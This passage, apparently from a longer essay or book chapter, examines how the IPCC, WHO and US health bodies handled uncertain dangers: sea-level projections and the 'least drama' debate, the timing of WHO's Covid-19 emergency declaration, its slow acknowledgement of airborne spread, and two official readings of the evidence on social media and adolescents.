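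*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the fixed vocabulary that IPCC authors use to express their certainty. "Confidence" runs from very low to very high and depends on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. "Likelihood" is a probability, with "likely" meaning at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. A "likely" range can therefore be correct and still leave a one in three chance that the true value lies outside it. If half of that chance, about 17%, is on the worse side, a coastal planner who would act on a 2% risk needs to know about outcomes well beyond the published range.

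Governments usually take about a week to approve the summary line by line. Kari De Pryck, a social scientist who observed IPCC meetings from 2014 to 2022, describes the procedure in *Governmental Approval*. Delegates discuss each sentence with the authors and send difficult ones to a small group or an informal huddle in the corridor. If they still disagree, they can record the dispute in a footnote or the minutes, or delete the sentence. Changing a statement without the authors' consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism, though authors face pressure to compromise. When governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from a 2014 summary, the authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

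Governments can soften the text. In 2023 Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line did not appear, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. De Pryck notes that authors may censor themselves when they expect a fight. But she thinks most government comments make the summary clearer, and governments do not edit the underlying chapters line by line. Approval is meant to make it hard for governments to disown the findings, although the United States declared in 2018 that approving a summary did not mean endorsing all of its findings.

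### The "least drama" thesis

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to choose the less alarming of the conclusions open to them. They called this "erring on the side of least drama" and thought it was clearest in the IPCC's volumes on physical science.

They gathered other researchers' comparisons of IPCC projections with later events, and did not test any forecasts themselves. Stefan Rahmstorf, a German climate scientist, and colleagues had found in 2007 that sea level rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, while the IPCC's 2001 report had projected less than 2. Temperatures had risen in line with the upper part of the projected range. In 2008 Roger Pielke Jr. found that sea level had risen faster than two of three earlier IPCC reports projected. The other, the first report from 1990, had projected too much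 warming and too much sea-level rise. *The Copenhagen Diagnosis*, a 2009 review by an international group of scientists, added that Arctic summer sea ice was shrinking much faster than any model in the IPCC's 2007 report had simulated.

These results are weaker evidence of bias than they look. As Brysse and colleagues acknowledge, the 2007 study and the 2009 review used much of the same data, and Rahmstorf was an author of both. Thirteen years is also a short time for judging sea-level rise. The IPCC (2007) estimated that natural variability might account for about 1 millimetre a year of the rise between 1993 and 2003, which would explain most of the gap between 2 and 3.3 millimetres a year.

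The IPCC's view of how warming would affect hurricanes was close to that of a separate panel of ten experts, and slightly more forceful, which suggests little bias either way. Permafrost is a better example of understatement. Frozen ground holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere, and the IPCC's projections had left out the warming that would follow if some of it escaped. Scientists did not know how large this effect would be, but they knew that leaving it out made the projections milder.

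Brysse and colleagues trace the bias mainly to the norms of science. Scientists value restraint and objectivity, and a frightening conclusion can make them look emotional to their peers. They also put the burden of proof on whoever challenges an accepted view, and their usual statistical tests guard more strictly against false positives than against missed effects. The researchers think scientists are especially afraid of overstating a danger, because a general fear of being wrong would not by itself push errors in one direction.

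Political attacks also encourage understatement. After the IPCC's 1995 report attributed global warming to human activity, the fossil fuel industry vilified Ben Santer, the lead author of the relevant chapter. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, thought this had made later authors more cautious. *The real reason some scientists downplay the risks of climate change* (The Guardian, 2019) explains that scientists also worry officials will mistake open disagreement for ignorance and use it to justify inaction. A committee that wants to present a united view may therefore leave out its members' more extreme estimates.

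Some of the most direct evidence comes from interviews. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". The thesis predicts such a gap between private and published estimates. One person's impression can't show how common the gap is, but an anonymous survey of IPCC authors could. Researchers collected flu experts' private estimates in a similar way in 1976.

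Brysse and colleagues also discuss an alarm that proved wrong. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring, because its aircraft had found very high levels of chlorine monoxide there. The late winter was warmer than expected, so the cloud particles needed for the ozone-destroying reactions did not form, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf. A spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release "until we have a complete story to tell".

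NASA was right about the chemistry, and in the winter of 2010–11 the Arctic did lose about as much ozone as the Antarctic loses in some years. The forecast would have held up better if NASA had stressed that it depended on the weather. Waiting for a complete explanation is a poor remedy, because Molina and Rowland would then have said nothing about CFCs in 1974.

### Sea level in the 2007 report

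The best-known example of alleged understatement is the sea-level table in the IPCC's 2007 report. The report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, compared with the last two decades of the twentieth century. The range covered six emissions scenarios.

In a post on the climate science blog RealClimate (2007), Rahmstorf broke down the sea level rise projected for the scenario with the most warming. The central estimates were 28 centimetres from seawater expanding as it warmed and 12 from mountain glaciers. Changes at the surface of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets took away 3, because extra snowfall outweighed melting in the models. Faster ice flow into the sea added 3, for a total of 40.

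The estimate for ice flow was the weakest. Ice sheets lose ice by sliding into the sea as well as by melting, and glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica had recently sped up, partly because they had lost the floating ice shelves that held them back. Existing models could not simulate this properly, so the authors assumed that the extra flow would continue at its 1993–2003 rate. They labelled the table as excluding "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". In the text, they explained that the top of the range would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres if the extra flow grew in line with temperature, and that they could not rule out larger values or give an upper bound.

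According to Brysse and colleagues, the authors had at least three other options: using the existing ice-sheet models with a warning, publishing several rough estimates, or presenting their figures as a probable lower bound. But new observations had discredited the models, and the rough estimates had not yet passed peer review. Richard Alley, a glaciologist and lead author, recalled that many people wanted to extrapolate the trend and that "we dug our heels in". Almost immediately, new findings seemed to support this caution, including a Greenland glacier that had sped up and then slowed down.

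The way the IPCC organised its work made the problem worse. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) used interviews and documents to study why the IPCC's 2007 report gave no figure for the West Antarctic ice sheet. The 2001 report had included an upper bound for how fast the ice sheet might disintegrate in the long term. New data were the main reason for dropping it, but new writing teams and a new chapter structure made agreement harder. The IPCC's separate group on climate impacts published a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea-level rise. In extracts reproduced by the climate scientist Judith Curry (2012) in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, the researchers say that nobody they interviewed mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. This counts against the idea that group pressure forced the writers into a mild conclusion.

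Many journalists treated the new range as good news. They reported that the IPCC had cut its maximum from 88 centimetres to 59, but the two figures measured different things. Rahmstorf's adjustments show how little the projection had really changed:

| Top of the projected range | Centimetres |
|---|---|
| 2001 report, as published | 88 |
| Without its extra allowance for uncertainty about land ice | 70 |
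| For 2095 instead of 2100 | 65 |
| With a 90% range instead of a 95% range | 62 |
| 2007 report, as published | 59 |

Rahmstorf was in the German delegation at the Paris meeting that approved the summary. The delegation proposed taking the ice-flow estimate out of the table and discussing it only in the text, so that readers would know exactly what the range covered. No one supported the idea, and the IPCC authors objected partly because they could not recalculate the range quickly. In this case at least, government delegates asked for more clarity, and the scientists had left out rapid changes in ice flow before the meeting.

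The paper acknowledged its uncertainties, but most readers remembered the range and forgot the warning, as they had with the academy's ozone estimates. The label "probable lower bound" would have been harder to misread. It would also have fit the paper's own calculations, in which the projected rise was 2 centimetres smaller if the recent acceleration faded, and the top of the range was 10 to 20 centimetres higher if the acceleration grew with temperature.

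The IPCC's 2021 report projected a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 under very high emissions. Even the bottom of that range is above the maximum in the IPCC's 2007 report, although the scenarios and dates differ slightly. This suggests the 2007 figures were too low, but the comparison is between two forecasts, and nobody will know the actual rise for decades.

### Hansen's charge of reticence

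James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, thought the problem went well beyond one table. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), he described testifying in a lawsuit that sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The car makers' lawyer asked him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed, and he couldn't think of one on the spot, though several had told him privately that they were deeply worried.

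Hansen argued that scientists fear "crying wolf" more than "fiddling while Rome burns" because the embarrassment of a false alarm would come sooner than a flood. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet, and Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called the warning alarmist as more authoritative. He also thought that cautious scientists had an advantage in getting research funding. After he published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group.

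James Hansen's best evidence of scientists' reticence came from a conference in 1989, the year after he told Congress that global warming had begun. Participants told a reporter for *Science* that most of them would probably agree with him in a secret ballot. They were bothered that he was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". Their reluctance may have reflected real doubt as well as fear, but Congress would have been better informed if it had known that most of them probably agreed.

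Hansen's own forecast shows why colleagues hesitated. He supposed that the ice sheets would add 1 centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that this contribution would double every decade. Over nine decades the total is:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 centimetres

Hansen's figure of about 5 metres of sea level rise this century assumes that the ice sheets' contribution doubles every ten years. If it doubled every twenty years instead, the total would be about 52 centimetres. Hansen admitted that he could not prove his doubling time was right. The IPCC could reasonably decline to publish his figure as a forecast, but it could have used the calculation to show how much the result depended on the unknown doubling time.

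Hansen wrote that "reticence is fine for the IPCC" because caution helped make its conclusions authoritative, but he wanted the National Academy of Sciences to produce a separate, plainly written report on the ice sheets. This division of labour is sensible, provided that policymakers hear about both reports.

### The case against a bias

Gavin Schmidt, a climate modeller at NASA, called the evidence for reticence "weak tea" in a later post on RealClimate. He pointed out that some scientists are happy to make dramatic predictions. In the 2010s a few forecast the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice by extending a curve, and Schmidt and others criticised them because the forecasts had no physical basis. He thought the sea-level case showed a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning rather than a dislike of drama.

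Schmidt's explanation fits the 2007 report well, since the authors included what they could calculate and held the rest constant. Another climate scientist replied to Schmidt that dramatic forecasts were the exception, and that anyone who made one risked ridicule and public attacks. Both explanations could be partly true. The result for a coastal planner is the same either way, but the remedies differ. Assessments need anonymous estimates and more room for dissent if scientists avoid drama, and a prominent list of missing processes, with a rough size for each, if scientists avoid what they can't calculate.

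Past temperature projections give little support to the idea of a general bias. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) tested 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the observations, and the number rose to 14 after correction for differences between assumed and actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. This shows that the models had the link between greenhouse gases and temperature about right. It is weaker evidence about how assessment panels word their conclusions or handle processes that the models leave out, which are the main concerns of the "least drama" thesis.

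The IPCC has also made a serious error that overstated the danger. Its 2007 volume on climate impacts stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if they kept shrinking at the same rate. The date came from a campaign group's report that relied on a magazine article, and it had no scientific basis. The IPCC expressed regret in January 2010. One mistake can't show which way errors usually lean, but this one shows that dramatic statements can pass IPCC review. The error appeared in a regional chapter, not in the summary for policymakers, which receives much closer scrutiny.

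In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist of Tulane University and three colleagues compared the IPCC's mid-1990s sea-level projections with about thirty years of satellite measurements. According to heise online's *Climate change*, the IPCC's most likely value was a rise of 8 centimetres, and the satellites recorded 9. The university's press release, Plaisance's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* (2025), called the projections "remarkably accurate". In 2008 Pielke had listed these projections among those that sea level was exceeding, so some of the apparent bias in early comparisons may have come from judging the forecasts too soon.

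However, the mid-1990s report underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by about 2 centimetres, which supports the critics' complaint about ice. The projected total was only 1 centimetre too low, so errors in the other contributions must have offset about half of the shortfall. They may not do so in future, because mountain glaciers hold only enough ice to raise sea level by a few tens of centimetres, while Greenland and West Antarctica together hold enough to raise it by about 13 metres.

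Regional tests do not show a consistent bias. *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* (Camargo et al., 2026) found that projections from the IPCC's fifth assessment agreed well with measurements across 96% of the ocean's area. Projections of total sea level were too high in some regions and too low in others, while projections of the part caused by added water, including meltwater, tended to be too high. These results make a bias in near-term forecasts less likely, but they don't show whether the IPCC understates a collapse that might begin later in the century.

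Overall, the evidence supports a narrower claim than Brysse and colleagues made. The IPCC has forecast temperature and total sea level fairly well, and its clearest understatements concern dangers its models could not simulate.

### Naming the worst case without predicting it

The IPCC's 2021 report dealt with such dangers more directly, under the heading of "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes". These are events that would do great damage and whose probability is low or poorly known, such as the collapse of an ice sheet or an abrupt change in ocean circulation. The report states that such outcomes "cannot be ruled out" and should be part of any risk assessment.

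The IPCC gave a separate figure for sea level rise, outside its likely range, for what might happen if poorly understood processes destabilised the ice sheets. The rise could then approach 2 metres by 2100 under very high emissions, though the IPCC had low confidence in this projection. In its later synthesis, the graph *Global mean sea level rise relative to 1900* shows this possibility as a dashed line, separate from the shaded ranges for likely outcomes. The line marks the 83rd percentile of projections that include these processes, so about one in six of them is higher.

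This graph is a clear improvement on the 2007 table. An engineer can check whether a flood barrier would survive a 2-metre rise, and a journalist who reproduces the graph will also reproduce the warning. The graph shows the danger without presenting it as probable, so it would not be a false alarm if the ice sheets stayed stable.

The approach can still mislead readers. The IPCC applies the label "low-likelihood" even to outcomes whose probability nobody knows well, and readers may take it as a finding that the chance is small. "Cannot be ruled out" could mean a probability of 10% or 0.1%, and a city that would build a higher barrier for a 2% risk needs to know which is closer to the truth. Even a wide range of expert estimates, with the disagreements shown, would help the city decide.

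## The World Health Organization and Covid-19

The IPCC took fourteen years, from its 2007 sea-level table to its 2021 report, to find a clear way to show a danger it could not rule out. In January 2020, WHO had only days to do the same. On 31 December 2019, it learned that hospitals in Wuhan, China, were treating patients for an unexplained pneumonia, and by the end of March the new coronavirus had reached nearly every country.

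Critics still argue about two of WHO's decisions from those months. WHO declared an international emergency perhaps eight days late. It also gave people wrong information about how the virus spread and took more than a year to correct it.

### Eight days in January

The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement that countries reached in 2005, let WHO's director-general declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after hearing from a committee of outside experts. An event may qualify if it meets at least two of four conditions:

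1. It has a serious impact on public health.
2. It is unusual or unexpected.
3. It carries a significant risk of international spread.
4. It carries a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade.

The committee was divided when it met on 22 January, and it advised against a declaration. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, reconvened it the next day, after Wuhan had announced new containment measures. WHO's (2020) statement after the second meeting listed 557 confirmed cases in China and 17 deaths. A quarter of the cases were severe, the virus was spreading between people, and Japan, South Korea and Thailand also had cases. The members were still divided, and several thought it too early for a declaration, which they considered "restrictive and binary". The committee asked WHO to consider creating an intermediate level of alert.

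On those figures, the outbreak met at least three of the four conditions. But the conditions only identify events that might be emergencies, and the members still had to judge whether this was one. They were franker than most committees. They let WHO publish their disagreement and told every country to prepare to find cases, isolate them and trace their contacts. This came close to stating their uncertainty, but they also gave a yes-or-no verdict, which was that the outbreak was not an emergency.

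A week later the numbers were much worse. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency* (2020) gives 7,711 confirmed cases and 170 deaths in China, and 83 cases in 18 other countries. The virus had passed from person to person in three of those countries. Tedros declared the emergency that day, 30 January. The committee believed countries could still interrupt the spread if they acted strongly, and it advised against restricting travel or trade.

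WHO's member states later asked for an outside review, led by two former heads of government. In its report *COVID-19* (2021), the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response judged that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an international public health emergency by 22 January. The panel praised WHO for alerting all governments by 5 January, but thought it had been too cautious about what it told them. The panel's companion report, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), explains that until 19 January WHO warned that the virus might spread between people while reporting no definitive evidence that it did. A hurried official could easily take this to mean that the virus did not spread between people. The panel would have preferred WHO to tell governments to assume that a new respiratory virus was spreading between people until shown otherwise.

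This is Szilard's rule from 1939. It is easier to defend for Covid-19 than as a general policy, because many respiratory viruses spread from person to person and the first precautions, such as masks for hospital staff, were cheap.

### Would an earlier declaration have helped?

Suppose governments had reacted to a declaration on 22 January exactly as they did to the real one, but eight days sooner. Known cases outside China rose from 83 on 30 January to 176 on 4 February, so they were doubling about every 4.6 days. In eight days, infections growing at that rate multiply by:

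2^(8/4.6) ≈ 3.3

Every measure would then have started when there were less than a third as many infections. The estimate is rough because countries were mostly testing people who had recently been in Wuhan, but it shows why a week can matter.

However, most governments hardly reacted to the declaration when it came. The panel called February 2020 "a lost month". Many countries took concerted action only after 11 March, when WHO had reports of 118,000 cases in 114 countries and described the outbreak as a pandemic. That was 41 days after the declaration, a wait about five times as long as the delay in making it.

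The Independent Panel gives two main reasons. Many governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the consequences were uncertain. Some also seem to have misunderstood the warning. The emergency declaration was WHO's highest level of alarm, but politicians and commentators kept waiting for the word "pandemic", which the regulations did not define.

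An earlier declaration alone would therefore probably have changed little. It would also have come too late to stop the travel that had already carried the virus out of Wuhan, which had few restrictions on movement before 23 January. Blunter advice in February might have helped more.

The panel reviewed 28 countries and found that those that acted early, including South Korea, New Zealand, Thailand and Vietnam, fared much better than those that waited. The comparison can't isolate the effect of speed, because the panel picked countries partly for their good or bad results, and several of the successful ones had rebuilt their health agencies after the SARS outbreak of 2003. But some early steps were clearly worth taking. In early February, Tedros warned of four-to-six-month delays in supplies of masks and protective suits, and a government that ordered them that week risked only having more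 than it needed.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a non-profit fund, acted before WHO's committee had met. By 20 January, when the world had fewer than 600 known cases, it was sponsoring vaccine candidates from Moderna and Oxford University. Unlike American officials in 1976, the coalition separated making a vaccine from giving it to people, so if the outbreak had died out, the coalition would have lost some money and nobody would have needed a vaccination.

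### Droplets and aerosols

WHO's second decision concerned the particles that carry the virus. People release wet particles of many sizes when they cough, talk or breathe. According to *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022), particles larger than about 100 micrometres (a tenth of a millimetre) fall to the ground within a metre or two. These droplets can infect someone only by landing in the eyes, nose or mouth. People can breathe in smaller particles, called aerosols, and some of these float for hours.

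WHO's guidance put the boundary between floating and falling particles at 5 micrometres. It therefore treated a huge range of breathable particles as if they dropped straight to the floor. A particle 100 micrometres across has 8,000 times the volume of one 5 micrometres across. Jimenez and colleagues trace the mistake to research on tuberculosis, which takes hold in the deepest part of the lung. Only particles smaller than about 5 micrometres can reach that far, and later writers apparently confused this size with the size at which particles stop floating.

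The distinction between droplets and aerosols affects what people should do. Keeping a distance and cleaning hands and surfaces help against droplets. Protection against aerosols also requires fresh air, less time indoors and tight-fitting masks.

Aerosols, like cigarette smoke, are most concentrated near the person who exhales them. Both theories therefore predict that most infections will happen at close range, so investigators cannot distinguish between them by counting close-range infections. They need cases in which people shared air without being near each other.

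### What people knew in March 2020

An outbreak in a Washington state choir provided one of the first well-documented clues. On 10 March, 61 members of the Skagit Valley Chorale rehearsed for two and a half hours, including one who had cold-like symptoms. County health officials (Hamner and colleagues) reported in May that 52 of the other 60 had fallen ill, 32 with confirmed and 20 with probable Covid-19, and that two people had died.

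One singer could hardly have sprayed droplets into the faces of 52 people. Singing also produces few droplets but many aerosols, according to *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*, a philosophical paper on pandemic science. But the singers had sat close together, stacked chairs and shared snacks, so the officials could not rule out droplets or contaminated surfaces. The outbreak made airborne spread much more likely but did not prove it.

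A report in *Nature* on the first Chinese cases had already raised the possibility of airborne transmission, and some Chinese public health announcements in February said it was happening. The case for droplet transmission was no stronger. Jimenez and colleagues cite a review from early in the pandemic that found no direct evidence that large droplets were the route of transmission for any disease.

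On 28 March WHO tweeted "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne" and called claims to the contrary misinformation. The Los Angeles Times broke the story of the choir the next day, so WHO could not have taken it into account in the tweet, but it could have done so at any time afterwards.

### The slow correction

Lidia Morawska, an aerosol scientist in Australia, had worried about airborne spread since February. After WHO's message, she and a Chinese colleague, Junji Cao, assembled 36 experts, who petitioned Tedros on 1 April. WHO replied on 16 April that airborne spread was mainly limited to medical procedures such as inserting a breathing tube, according to CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre in Minnesota that also runs a news service.

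The group went public on 6 July, when a medical journal published their appeal, supported by 239 scientists in 32 countries. CIDRAP reports that WHO acknowledged aerosol spread at a press conference the next day, but *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*, a study of Canadian news coverage, reports that WHO found the evidence unconvincing. WHO's written brief of 9 July supports the study's account.

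| Date | WHO's public position |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2020 | Droplets travel about one metre, and washing hands is the most effective protection |
| 28 March 2020 | The virus is "NOT airborne" |
| 9 July 2020 | Spread through aerosols from coughing, talking or breathing "has not been demonstrated" |
| November 2020 | Ventilation helps, with no explanation of the new advice |
| 30 April 2021 | Aerosols are important, though the text avoids the word "airborne" |
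| December 2021 | A web page states that airborne spread is important at both short and long range |
| April 2024 | New terminology for diseases that spread "through the air" |

Most of these changes appeared without a press conference or a campaign, so people who had learned the rules in March 2020 had little reason to notice them. Morawska's group argued that the first three months mattered most, because that was when governments were designing their measures and the public was paying closest attention.

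The 2024 terminology dropped the 5-micrometre boundary and referred to "infectious respiratory particles" of any size. Scientific American's *A Fight About Viruses in the Air Is Finally Over* welcomed the phrase "through the air" as something anyone could understand. Soumya Swaminathan, who had convened the work as WHO's chief scientist, expected it to take only a few more months when she left in November 2022, according to an interview reproduced by Medical Brief, but it took another seventeen months.

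### A doctrine from 1910

Jimenez and colleagues explain WHO's resistance largely through history. For some two thousand years doctors blamed many diseases on bad air. In the nineteenth century they discovered that several of the worst spread in other ways, cholera through water and malaria through mosquitoes. In 1910 Charles Chapin, an influential American health official, concluded that most common infections spread through contact or through droplets at close range.

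Chapin had little evidence against airborne spread, but he had found that people would not take care to avoid contact while they believed that the air was infectious. He therefore recommended "discarding" airborne infection as a working hypothesis, and his successors came to treat the absence of airborne spread as an established fact.

Researchers then interpreted new evidence in light of the droplet theory. During the Second World War, American researchers reduced crowding in military barracks and saw less disease. They took this as support for droplet transmission because they assumed that distance would make no difference to an airborne infection. But exhaled aerosols also become less concentrated with distance, so the result fitted either theory.

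Proving airborne spread took far more work. Researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years, and about three animals a month caught the disease. A control group breathed the same air after ultraviolet light had killed the bacteria, and none of its animals caught the disease. This experiment, completed in 1962, finally persuaded doctors that tuberculosis was airborne. Doctors did not accept that measles and chickenpox were airborne until the 1980s, when investigators documented infections between people who had never been in the same room.

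WHO set a similarly uneven standard for Covid-19. It commissioned a review of airborne transmission that considered only whether researchers had recovered live virus from the air. Scientists had not managed this even for tuberculosis, measles or chickenpox. The reviewers also objected that studies of suspected airborne outbreaks could not rule out droplets or surfaces. Studies of close-range outbreaks could not rule out aerosols either, but nobody applied that test to the droplet theory.

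Several of these historians, including Morawska, were parties to the dispute, so they were unlikely to find that WHO's advisers had a good case. *Why Did It Take the World Health Organization So Long to Acknowledge* (Sandman, 2022) is more cautious. Peter Sandman, an American risk communication consultant, wrote in 2021 that both droplets and aerosols mattered and that experts still disagreed about their relative importance. The complaint about the unequal burden of proof is still fair, because that burden would have been a mistake even if droplets had turned out to be the main route.

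### Masks for the staff at the bedside

The dispute affected hospitals and care homes most directly. A surgical mask stops large droplets but leaves gaps at the edges, while a respirator such as an N95 seals against the face and filters out aerosols. If aerosols came mainly from a few medical procedures, only the staff who performed them needed respirators.

British guidance followed this reasoning into 2021. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos, 2021) points out that the staff who qualified for respirators were mostly senior doctors, while junior colleagues who looked after coughing patients in badly ventilated rooms could rarely get one. Later studies found that breathing, talking and coughing released more aerosols than many of the listed procedures.

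In Quebec, the director of public health went further and in June 2020 forbade health workers to use N95 masks outside a few designated procedures. The nurses' union challenged the ban at a labour tribunal in July. By the time the health minister confirmed that there were enough N95s, more than 17,000 health workers in the province had caught the virus. The tribunal ruled for the nurses in March 2021. A group of 109 health professionals, mostly doctors and nurses with a background in infectious diseases, protested that the benefits of N95s were unproven and that wearing them for long hours causes headaches and skin injuries.

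These figures don't show how many infections respirators would have prevented, since some workers caught the virus at home or from colleagues during breaks. The ban is still hard to justify because, when supplies are adequate, wearing an unnecessary respirator causes some discomfort, while a worker who goes without a needed one might die.

The droplet theory also misdirected effort elsewhere. Schools spent heavily on plastic screens, which may have increased transmission by blocking airflow. In one part of British Columbia, officials had classroom windows screwed shut after teachers opened them.

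### Why WHO held on

WHO's explanation was that the studies of aerosols were flawed and the evidence was not strong enough. The advisers who judged that evidence were mostly hospital specialists in infectious disease, trained to put randomised trials above other kinds of evidence. Trials are the best way to test a drug but are poorly suited to measuring how far a particle floats. The committee did not include the physicists and engineers who knew about that. The molecular biologists who judged recombinant DNA in 1974 had a similar gap in their expertise.

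Officials also worried about a shortage of respirators. By March 2020, the world's factories could not meet about 40% of the need for protective equipment. Greenhalgh and colleagues note that health inspectors in some newly affected countries were wearing scarce full-body suits, which looked excessive. A shortage is a good reason to reserve respirators for nurses, but it is not evidence about how a virus spreads. Officials who let it influence their description of the science made it harder for nurses to argue that they needed respirators at all.

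Sandman suggests that WHO was also afraid of looking alarmist again after the criticism of its response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. The idea of a deadly virus drifting through a room is frightening, and health officials tend to switch from warning people to calming them once a crisis begins. He adds that WHO sees its scientific role as certifying what most experts agree on, so it will always lag behind fast-moving research, which he considers arguably a strength. But a body that certifies the consensus has a special duty to announce when it changes, and WHO found that difficult. When Sandman's colleague and wife, Jody Lanard, drafted six guidelines on outbreak communication for WHO in 2005, its member states adopted five and rejected the one about acknowledging mistakes and apologising for them.

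In November 2022, as she prepared to leave WHO, Swaminathan acknowledged that it should have described the virus as airborne "much earlier, based on the available evidence", according to The Independent's *World Health Organisation chief admits key error*. She also defended her colleagues, pointing out that WHO had talked about ventilation and masks even while it avoided the word "airborne".

### What WHO could have said

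By late March 2020 WHO was raising an alarm about Covid-19 as a whole, but it was also reassuring people that the virus was not airborne. Nobody had done the kind of search for airborne spread that could justify this reassurance, so WHO had good grounds to say instead that it did not know.

Sandman thought the message would have been acceptable if it had begun "So far, most experts tentatively believe". A fuller version, using only what people knew that month, might have read:

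> We do not yet know how much Covid-19 spreads through the air. Most of the infectious disease specialists who advise us think it spreads mainly through droplets at close range. Some experts on airborne particles think people also catch it by breathing shared indoor air, and they may be right. Until we know more, please keep your distance, wash your hands, open windows and avoid crowded rooms. Respirators are in short supply, so please leave them for health workers. If we find that people caught the virus across a room, we will change this advice and say so.

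WHO could have strengthened this advice by asking both groups of experts for a probability of airborne spread and publishing the two figures. It did not need an exact figure to give the advice, though. Opening a window has almost no downside, so even a 5% chance of airborne spread would justify recommending it. Telling everybody to wear a respirator would have required a much higher probability, because the public would have been competing with nurses for respirators.

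A hedged message has drawbacks. Journalists tend to cut the qualifications, and some people would have ignored the advice or, as Chapin feared, stopped taking other precautions. But WHO could have revised a hedged message within days of the choir outbreak without contradicting itself. Because it had announced a "FACT" in capital letters, it could change course only by admitting that the statement was wrong. By contrast, according to Greenhalgh and colleagues, Japan's government made no firm statement early on about how the virus spread, and it accepted and acted on airborne spread sooner than most Western governments.

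### A new level of alarm

WHO's member states agreed on changes to the International Health Regulations on 1 June 2024. The amendments introduced a new warning level, the "pandemic emergency", according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 (WHO, *Headlines*, 2025). The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, reports that the United States and a few other countries opted out, mostly on grounds of national sovereignty.

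A pandemic emergency is a more serious form of the existing emergency. Rau's IAS's *New Definition of Pandemic Emergency*, an Indian study guide, summarises the criteria as a communicable disease that spreads widely, overloads health systems, disrupts society and the economy, and needs rapid international action. The legal text also covers a disease at high risk of doing these things, so the director-general can declare a pandemic emergency before health systems are overloaded.

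The reform addresses the confusion of February 2020, when WHO had already issued its highest alert but governments kept waiting for the word "pandemic". It does not add the level below a full emergency that the emergency committee had asked for in January, for an outbreak that experts could not yet agree about, so a committee as divided as that one would still have to either declare an emergency or not. WHO does not appear to have declared a pandemic emergency yet, so nobody knows whether governments would respond to one any faster.

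## Social media and adolescents: two official readings of the same evidence

WHO had only weeks to judge a new virus, but by 2023 teenagers had been using social media for well over a decade. Even so, two US bodies that assessed its effects on them that year reached conclusions that sounded contradictory. In May the Surgeon General, the federal government's leading spokesperson on public health, warned that nobody had shown social media to be safe for young people. In December a committee of the National Academies found that research had not shown that it harmed them as a group.

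Both statements can be true. The two bodies had read much of the same research and differed mainly over what to do while the answer was unknown.

### What each body concluded

The May warning was *Social Media and Youth Mental Health* (2023), an advisory from Vivek Murthy, then U.S. Surgeon General. The office reserves advisories for urgent problems. Murthy saw signs of a "profound risk of harm" to young people's mental health. He also acknowledged that the country lacked "enough evidence to determine if social media is sufficiently safe", and called for immediate action to make it safer.

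The National Academies' *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024), a consensus study first released in December 2023, did not find enough support for the claim that social media "causes changes in adolescent health at the population level". Its committee recognised that some adolescents are harmed, but thought broad restrictions on their access "neither practical nor desirable".

| | Surgeon General | National Academies |
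|---|---|---|
| Search | Databases and experts' suggestions, favouring existing reviews | Mostly work from January 2018 to May 2023, plus landmark studies |
| Surveys | Among 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, those online more than three hours a day had twice the risk of poor mental health | A meta-analysis of over 200 papers found small links with anxiety and depression, and also with feeling connected |
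| Repeated measurements | A British study found girls of 11 to 13 and boys of 14 to 15 especially sensitive | The same British study, and a Dutch one that found no overall link with self-esteem |
| Experiments | Facebook's arrival at colleges, and two trials of using social media less | A trial with teenagers browsing Instagram; the committee called randomised studies extremely rare |
| Particular harms | Reviews on sleep (42 studies), cyberbullying (36) and body image (20) | Sleep, body image, attention and compulsive use, set against benefits for isolated teenagers |

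Neither body claimed to have covered everything. The committee worked quickly by the academies' standards, publishing eleven months after its first meeting.

### Why the answers differ

Murthy put the burden of proof on the companies. He pointed out that American law requires toy makers to pass safety tests and drug companies to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and he wanted a similar "safety-first approach" for social media. The committee asked whether the research justified a claim of cause and effect. From the same inconclusive evidence, Murthy could conclude that social media had not been shown to be safe, and the committee that it had not been shown to be harmful.

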